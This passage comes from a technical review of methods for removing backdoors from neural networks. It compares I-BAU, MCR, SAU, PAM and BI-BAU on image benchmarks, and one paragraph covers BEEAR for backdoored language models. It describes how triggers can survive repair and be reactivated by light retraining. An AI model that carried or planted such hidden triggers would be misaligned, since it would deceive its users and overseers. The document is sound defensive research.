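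Zeng and colleagues compared I-BAU with six other defences. Two of them were Neural Cleanse and fine-pruning. DeepInspect and TABOR reconstruct triggers, as Neural Cleanse does, and Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) uses a second network as a teacher to guide fine-tuning. The sixth, differentially private training, adds noise while training a new network, so it needs the poisoned training data. They did not test MCR. On CIFAR-10, some of the attack success rates were:

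| Attack | No defence | Neural Cleanse | Fine-pruning | NAD | I-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 98% | 9% | 97% | 12% | 12% |
| Blended picture | 100% | 34% | 90% | 13% | 13% |
| Smooth pattern | 99% | 47% | 9% | 54% | 18% |
| Trojan watermark | 100% | 6% | 100% | 1% | 3% |
| White square, all labels targeted | 85% | 83% | 66% | 2% | 10% |

I-BAU is the most consistent defence, though others often do better against a given trigger. Across all seven single-target attacks, it reduced the ASR to 3–18% and kept clean accuracy at 82–84%, compared with about 85% before repair. NAD also did well on most triggers, but its clean accuracy fell to 43–79%. On GTSRB, I-BAU left an ASR of at most 5.1% in the single-target attacks, and clean accuracy rose slightly, to 98–99%.

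One weakness of the CIFAR-10 results is that Zeng and colleagues did not fix the number of rounds in advance. For each attack, they reported I-BAU at the round where its clean accuracy had fallen to about the level of the most effective baseline. A real defender could not do this, because identifying that baseline requires the trigger. The GTSRB results are more reliable because they all come after 100 rounds.

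I-BAU also worked with very little data. Against the Trojan watermark on CIFAR-10, it achieved 80.1% clean accuracy and a 5.2% ASR with 500 clean images, and 76.9% and 4.0% with 100. With 100 images, Neural Cleanse and fine-pruning left the ASR above 97%, while DeepInspect lowered it to 1.1% but kept only 69.5% accuracy. The test used only this trigger, which may be an easy one. Zeng and colleagues observe elsewhere that I-BAU finds the Trojan triggers more easily than others, probably because the attacker has optimized them.

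The hardest case was a CIFAR-10 network with all seven triggers, each aimed at a different label. I-BAU needed more than 200 rounds. It lowered clean accuracy from 86.0% to 77.4% and left an average ASR of 13.0%. NAD did about as well, with 77.4% accuracy and a 10.9% ASR. On GTSRB, I-BAU handled the seven triggers more easily and kept 99.1% accuracy.

The abstract says that I-BAU is more than 13 times faster than the most efficient baseline against single-target attacks, but the paper's timings do not support this. On CIFAR-10, I-BAU took 6.82 seconds on average, compared with 45.33 for fine-pruning (6.6 times faster) and 79.90 for NAD (11.7 times faster). On GTSRB, it was about 10 times faster than either. The timings measure how long each method took to bring the ASR below 20%, but a defender without the trigger cannot tell when that happens. Zeng and colleagues note that the same experiments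 took more rounds on other graphics cards.

### Triggers that are not one fixed addition

I-BAU's formula describes a trigger as one pattern added to every image, but many attacks don't work this way. WaNet warps each image slightly, so the change to each pixel depends on the image. The input-aware attack generates a different pattern for each image. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023) object in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* that I-BAU therefore has no guarantee against such triggers.

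Zeng and colleagues had anticipated this and tested I-BAU against both attacks on CIFAR-10. It reduced WaNet's ASR from 99.6% to 10.8% and the input-aware attack's from 99.2% to 9.6%, and clean accuracy fell by at most 1.5 percentage points. The method can therefore work outside its assumptions, but they tested one network per attack and offered no theory of why it works. For WaNet they also lowered the learning rate from their usual 0.1 to 0.0001, and a defender who does not know the attack would not know to make that change.

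The alternative that Wei and colleagues propose, Shared Adversarial Unlearning (SAU), goes back to a separate perturbation for each image. If a trigger changes an image by no more than the search permits, then adversarial training against every permitted change also covers the trigger. But most of the changes that fool a network have nothing to do with the backdoor, and resisting all of them costs accuracy. SAU narrows the search by keeping a copy of the original backdoored network. A triggered image that still works after partial repair must fool both networks into giving the same wrong label, so SAU looks for changes that do this:

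1. For each clean image, find a small change that raises the loss on both the original network and the one under repair, while keeping their predictions similar.
2. Update the network under repair so that it labels the changed image correctly, or at least differently from the original network.
3. Repeat with the updated network.

Wei and colleagues prove that the error rate on these shared examples, plus a term for images on which the trigger never worked, is at least as high as the backdoor's success rate and no higher than the error rate under ordinary adversarial training. In practice they drop that term and replace the error rates with losses that can be used for training, so the guarantee doesn't apply exactly. SAU alternates between its two problems without a hypergradient, which suggests that alternation can work when the search is better suited to the task.

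The proof also requires the trigger to lie within the search's size limit. SAU allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. It failed against WaNet on Tiny ImageNet, where the largest change to a pixel averaged 0.348, but succeeded on CIFAR-10, where the average was 0.172. Zeng and colleagues recommend setting I-BAU's size limit high. In their tests on GTSRB, I-BAU removed the backdoor with little loss of accuracy when the limit was above the trigger's size.

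*BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) extended the minimax idea to language models. Because text consists of discrete tokens, the method looks for one perturbation of the model's internal activations that causes unwanted behaviour, then trains the model to behave safely despite it, again without a hypergradient. Across eight backdoored models, the ASR fell from 47–99% to below 10%, but the method may work less well if the defender's examples of unwanted behaviour differ greatly from what the attacker planted.

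## 2022 to 2026: how the methods fare in other researchers' tests

Peng and colleagues tested MCR and I-BAU alongside their own new defence, TSC. They gave each defence 5% of the clean training data (2,500 images for CIFAR-10) and counted a repair as successful if the ASR fell below 15%. Their main CIFAR-10 results cover eight attacks at two poison ratios each. Of these 16 cases, MCR succeeded in one, I-BAU in seven, SAU in 14 and TSC in all 16.

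Their full CIFAR-10 results add more attacks and a higher poison ratio. MCR succeeded in 5 of 35 cases, I-BAU in 19, SAU in 31 and TSC in 35, excluding one case in which the attack failed to implant a backdoor. The table shows the ASR after repair for five of the attacks. Blended uses the Hello Kitty trigger, LF adds a low-frequency pattern, and SIG adds a wave pattern but leaves the labels of the poisoned images correct.

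| Attack | MCR, 10% poisoned | MCR, 5% | MCR, 1% | I-BAU, 10% poisoned | I-BAU, 5% | I-BAU, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2% | 8% | 18% | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| Blended | 98% | 99% | 93% | 10% | 35% | 26% |
| SSBA | 88% | 92% | 66% | 4% | 1.5% | 5% |
| LF | 95% | 97% | 84% | 28% | 46% | 69% |
| SIG | 1% | 96% | 86% | 4% | 8% | 38% |

MCR hardly changed clean accuracy in the 16 main cases. Accuracy sometimes rose, and it never fell by as much as half a point. I-BAU lowered it by 3 to 7 points in 14 of the 16. On ImageNet100, a set of larger photographs in 100 classes, I-BAU lowered clean accuracy by more than 10 points in 13 of 16 cases and still left the attack success rate above 15% in ten. MCR removed no working backdoor in the main ImageNet100 results, and in one case the attack success rate rose from 33% to 77%.

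Judging the methods by attack success rate (ASR) alone makes the more aggressive ones look better than they are. On the GTSRB traffic-sign dataset, I-BAU twice reduced the ASR to zero by ruining the network, and clean accuracy fell from about 98% to 14% in one case and 6% in the other. SAU also lowered accuracy from 93% to 65% when tested against BadNets on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training data poisoned.

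### Why the results differ from the original papers

Peng and colleagues describe the one-model version of MCR, which Zhao and colleagues treated as a fallback. This version is necessary when a benchmark gives every defence only one suspect network, but the results provide little evidence about how well MCR works with a curve between two separately trained networks, the version that produced the main results in 2020.

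TSC also had an advantage in tuning. Peng and colleagues chose TSC's settings after averaging results over 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, and ran MCR at the same point on the curve, t = 0.4, with 200 passes over the data. Better tuning might have helped MCR in some cases but probably not against SSBA, where the loss on triggered images stayed low along the whole curve.

The original result holds for the trigger that Zhao and colleagues used. Against BadNets at a 10% poison ratio, MCR left an ASR of 2%, close to their figures. It failed mostly against other triggers and at lower ratios. Four of its five successes came at 10%, which fits the finding by Wu and colleagues that heavily poisoned networks can be easier to clean. SIG may also be easier to remove at 10% because it poisons only images of the target class. On CIFAR-10, that ratio uses up the whole class, so training includes no ordinary examples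 of it. The network's clean accuracy therefore starts at 84% instead of 93%, and training on clean images has a lot to correct.

Results also depend on the network's architecture, and which architecture does best varies by attack. With 5% of the data poisoned, MCR left LF's ASR at 97% on a ResNet and 1% on a VGG network. It left BadNets' ASR at 8% on the ResNet, 55% on the VGG and 70% on an Inception network.

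I-BAU's results are easier to reconcile. Zeng and colleagues reported an ASR of 13% against Blended at a 20% poison ratio. Peng and colleagues found nearly the same ASR at a 10% ratio, with half as many clean images. They found a much higher ASR only at lower ratios, which Zeng and colleagues did not test in their main experiments. Peng and colleagues also allowed at most five rounds, while Zeng and colleagues used 100 on GTSRB, though the two papers may count rounds differently.

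MCR can work without labels, an advantage that these image-classification results don't show. Some networks learn general image features by matching altered versions of the same picture, and a user later adds a small classifier for a particular task. MCR brought the ASR below 15% in four of six tests on backdoored networks of this kind. I-BAU needs labels, so it had to be applied to the network and the added classifier together. It lowered the ASR to 7–17% but reduced accuracy by 20 to 59 points. However, MCR failed completely on CLIP, a network that learns by matching images with captions.

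BackdoorBench is the earlier and much broader set of tests. Wu and colleagues built it because new defences were usually compared with few others on few datasets. It tests 32 defences, including MCR, I-BAU and SAU, against 20 attacks. Across four architectures, four datasets and five poison ratios, this gives 11,492 pairings of an attack with a defence. Much of the later research, including the tests by Peng and colleagues, uses its code. This makes studies easier to compare, but a flaw in the code can affect all of them.

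### What a repair costs

The usual measure of cost is the clean accuracy of the poisoned network before repair minus its accuracy afterwards. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, point out that this mixes the price of removing a backdoor with whatever the defence does to any network. They train a twin of the poisoned network with the same recipe and random seed but at most ten poisoned images, check that no backdoor has taken hold, and apply the same defence to it. Their main test uses BackdoorBench's BadNets attack on CIFAR-10 at a 10% ratio and repeats everything 11 times. The average losses in percentage points were:

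| Defence | Loss on the poisoned network | Loss on the twin |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 |

I-BAU removed the backdoor in all 11 runs, leaving an ASR of 5% or less. It lowered the twin's accuracy more than the poisoned network's, although the twin had no backdoor to remove, because the poisoned network started about two points lower (91.7% compared with 93.7%) and both ended near 88%. Subtracting the twin's accuracy loss from the poisoned network's would therefore give a negative figure for the effect of removing the backdoor. Xu and colleagues warn against interpreting the difference this way, because the two networks start from different levels, and recommend reporting both losses. I-BAU's effect on accuracy also varies a lot between runs. The 95% interval for the twin's loss is 4.0 to 7.4 points, so a single run is a poor guide.

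Peng and colleagues had found almost the same cost on a CIFAR-10 network with no poisoned data, which I-BAU lowered from 93.1% to 87.5%. MCR lowered it to 91.0%. This matters to a defender who only suspects a backdoor. If the probability that her network has one is p, the expected cost is

(1 − p) × loss on the twin + p × loss on the poisoned network.

At p = 10%, I-BAU would cost her about 5.5 points on average, mostly for repairing a network that needed no repair.

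Xu and colleagues also found a flaw in three of BackdoorBench's attacks, including WaNet and the input-aware attack. Networks usually train with a learning rate that falls towards the end. The attacks' original code lowers it in steps during runs of 600 to 1,000 passes. BackdoorBench shortened the runs to 100 passes but kept a schedule whose first reduction comes at pass 100, so the rate never falls and the networks are under-trained. Defences that train these networks further partly complete their training, and so seem to improve accuracy. Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD raised the accuracy of WaNet's twins by 1.8 points on average, but lowered it by 0.8 points once Xu and colleagues corrected the schedule. I-BAU lowered the accuracy of the under-trained WaNet twins by only 0.2 points, but the drop it caused in the properly trained BadNets twins is a better guide to its effect on a fully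 trained network.

Even a correct average can hide where the damage falls. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, measure the loss for each class c separately:

D_c = max(0, accuracy on c before repair − accuracy on c after repair).

In a test with 100 classes of equal size, a 30-point loss in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.3 points, and gains elsewhere can cancel even that. Song and colleagues repaired networks on three datasets after three attacks. For each method they picked the version with the highest overall accuracy among those with an ASR of at most 10%, which is generous because a defender cannot measure the ASR. They did not test MCR. Some of the results for I-BAU were:

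| Dataset and attack | Change in overall accuracy | Loss in the worst class |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | −2.3 | 9.2 |
| CIFAR-100, input-aware | −0.7 | 29.5 |
| GTSRB, BadNets | −1.0 | 29.4 |
| GTSRB, input-aware | +0.7 | 25.2 |

On GTSRB, I-BAU had the largest worst-class accuracy loss of any method against each of the three attacks. For a system that reads traffic signs, losing a quarter of its accuracy on one sign could matter more than a small gain overall. Part of any worst-class loss is due to chance, because with many classes and few test images in each, some class will do worse after almost any change. But chance alone doesn't easily explain why I-BAU's losses are so much larger than other methods' on the same test images.

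The defender cannot find the damage by checking only the attacker's target class, which suffered the largest loss in just one of I-BAU's 24 qualifying repairs. She could check every class, but 5% of CIFAR-100's training data gives her about 25 images per class, and she also needs those for the repair.

### Whether a low attack success rate means the backdoor is gone

An ASR near zero shows that the trigger no longer works on the repaired network, but the network may still retain what it learned about the trigger. To test this, Min and colleagues repaired backdoored networks with five methods, including I-BAU but not MCR, and then retrained them slightly on data that included a few triggered images. All five methods had produced a low ASR, but it rose quickly after the retraining. For two of the strongest, a pruning method called ANP and a fine-tuning method called FST, it rose by an average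 of 82 and 85 points, respectively.

Networks that had never had the backdoor kept a low ASR after the same retraining, so a few triggered images were not enough on their own to teach it. This makes the result convincing evidence about the repairs. ASR also stayed low in networks repaired by "exact purification", in which the defender knows the real trigger and fine-tunes on triggered images with their correct labels. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet with a 5% poison ratio, the average ASR of the exactly purified networks rose only from 1.3% to 2.2%. Thorough removal is therefore possible, at least for a defender who knows the trigger, which defenders normally don't.

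To find out why the other repairs were less durable, Min and colleagues examined the straight line between the backdoored weights W₀ and the repaired weights W₁:

W(t) = (1 − t)W₀ + tW₁.

At t = 0 the network has its full backdoor, and at t = 1 it has the low ASR of the repaired version. With exact purification, the ASR stayed low until more than 80% of the mix came from the backdoored network. With the other methods, more than 20% of the ASR had returned by the time the mix passed the halfway point. Min and colleagues conclude that ordinary repairs stop too soon, at weights where the trigger fails but that are still close enough to the backdoored ones for a little training to restore the backdoor.

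Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), makes the repair continue past that point. Since the defender lacks real triggered images, it uses imitations from BTI-DBF, a method that reconstructs triggers, and gives them their correct labels. One step of training goes as follows:

1. Start from the current weights W and move a distance ρ back towards the backdoored weights W₀.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss there, on clean images and imitation triggered ones.
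3. Return to W and use that gradient to update it.

An example with one weight shows the effect. The backdoored network is at W₀ = 0, and the loss on triggered images is (1 − W)² below W = 1 and zero above it. Ordinary training raises W from 0 and stops at 1, where the gradient becomes zero. With ρ = 0.5, PAM computes the gradient half a unit closer to the backdoored network, so it moves W further away, to 1.5, even though the loss at W itself is already zero at 1.

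On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, PAM reduced the average ASR from 99.1% to 2.2%, and retraining raised it only to 4.6%. Clean accuracy fell from 94.6% to 92.7%. The improvement supports Min and colleagues' explanation that the distance was too small, because PAM is designed to increase it. Protection was weaker in some settings, such as Tiny-ImageNet, where the ASR after retraining averaged 7.5% and was 14.3% for SSBA.

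Min and colleagues also used different values of ρ for different attacks on CIFAR-10, which a defender could not do without knowing the attack. They suggest choosing ρ so that clean accuracy stays above a set level, and found that results changed little once ρ exceeded 0.3.

In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) found that different patterns could still activate a backdoor after other defences had made its original trigger ineffective.

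### Unlearning as forgetting

In the most recent analysis of I-BAU's family of methods, *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers judge most defences by the network's predictions and pay too little attention to how its weights store the backdoor. They also argue that work on adversarial unlearning, the approach behind I-BAU and SAU, has concentrated on protecting clean accuracy and neglected what complete removal requires. When they repeated the retraining test on SAU, ANP and BTI-DBF, the ASR rose above 80% in most cases.

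Zhu and colleagues start from catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose an old skill while learning a new one. Researchers usually try to prevent this, but here the defender wants the network to forget only the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues describe the network's history as three tasks in sequence: the clean task, the backdoor and the unlearning. Earlier work had found that a network forgets an old task more severely when the new one is closely aligned with it. They therefore conclude that, for complete removal, the unlearning task should align with the backdoor and be orthogonal to the clean task, meaning that it should interfere with ordinary classification as little as possible.

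This may explain I-BAU's weaknesses. I-BAU searches for any shared change that raises the loss, even if it has little to do with the backdoor. Training against such a change could leave part of the backdoor in place and also reduce clean accuracy. However, the condition is only necessary, so meeting it does not guarantee that the backdoor is gone.

Their method, Blind Inversion-Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning (BI-BAU), keeps I-BAU's two-level structure, but its inner search tries to produce images that closely match the backdoor's features while keeping their original content. Zhu and colleagues call this a blind inversion problem because the defender must infer the trigger's effect without seeing the trigger. They solve it with expectation-maximization, a standard procedure that alternates between estimating hidden quantities and using those estimates to update the model. The outer training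 then minimizes the combined loss on these images and ordinary clean ones. One version works without knowing the attacker's target label, and another extends the method to networks that learn from images and text together.

Zhu and colleagues also criticize PAM for depending on BTI-DBF, which reconstructs triggers poorly when the backdoor's features are entangled with those the network uses for ordinary images. They report that BI-BAU works against such backdoors too, and that the ASR is low after repair and stays low after attempts to reactivate the backdoor.
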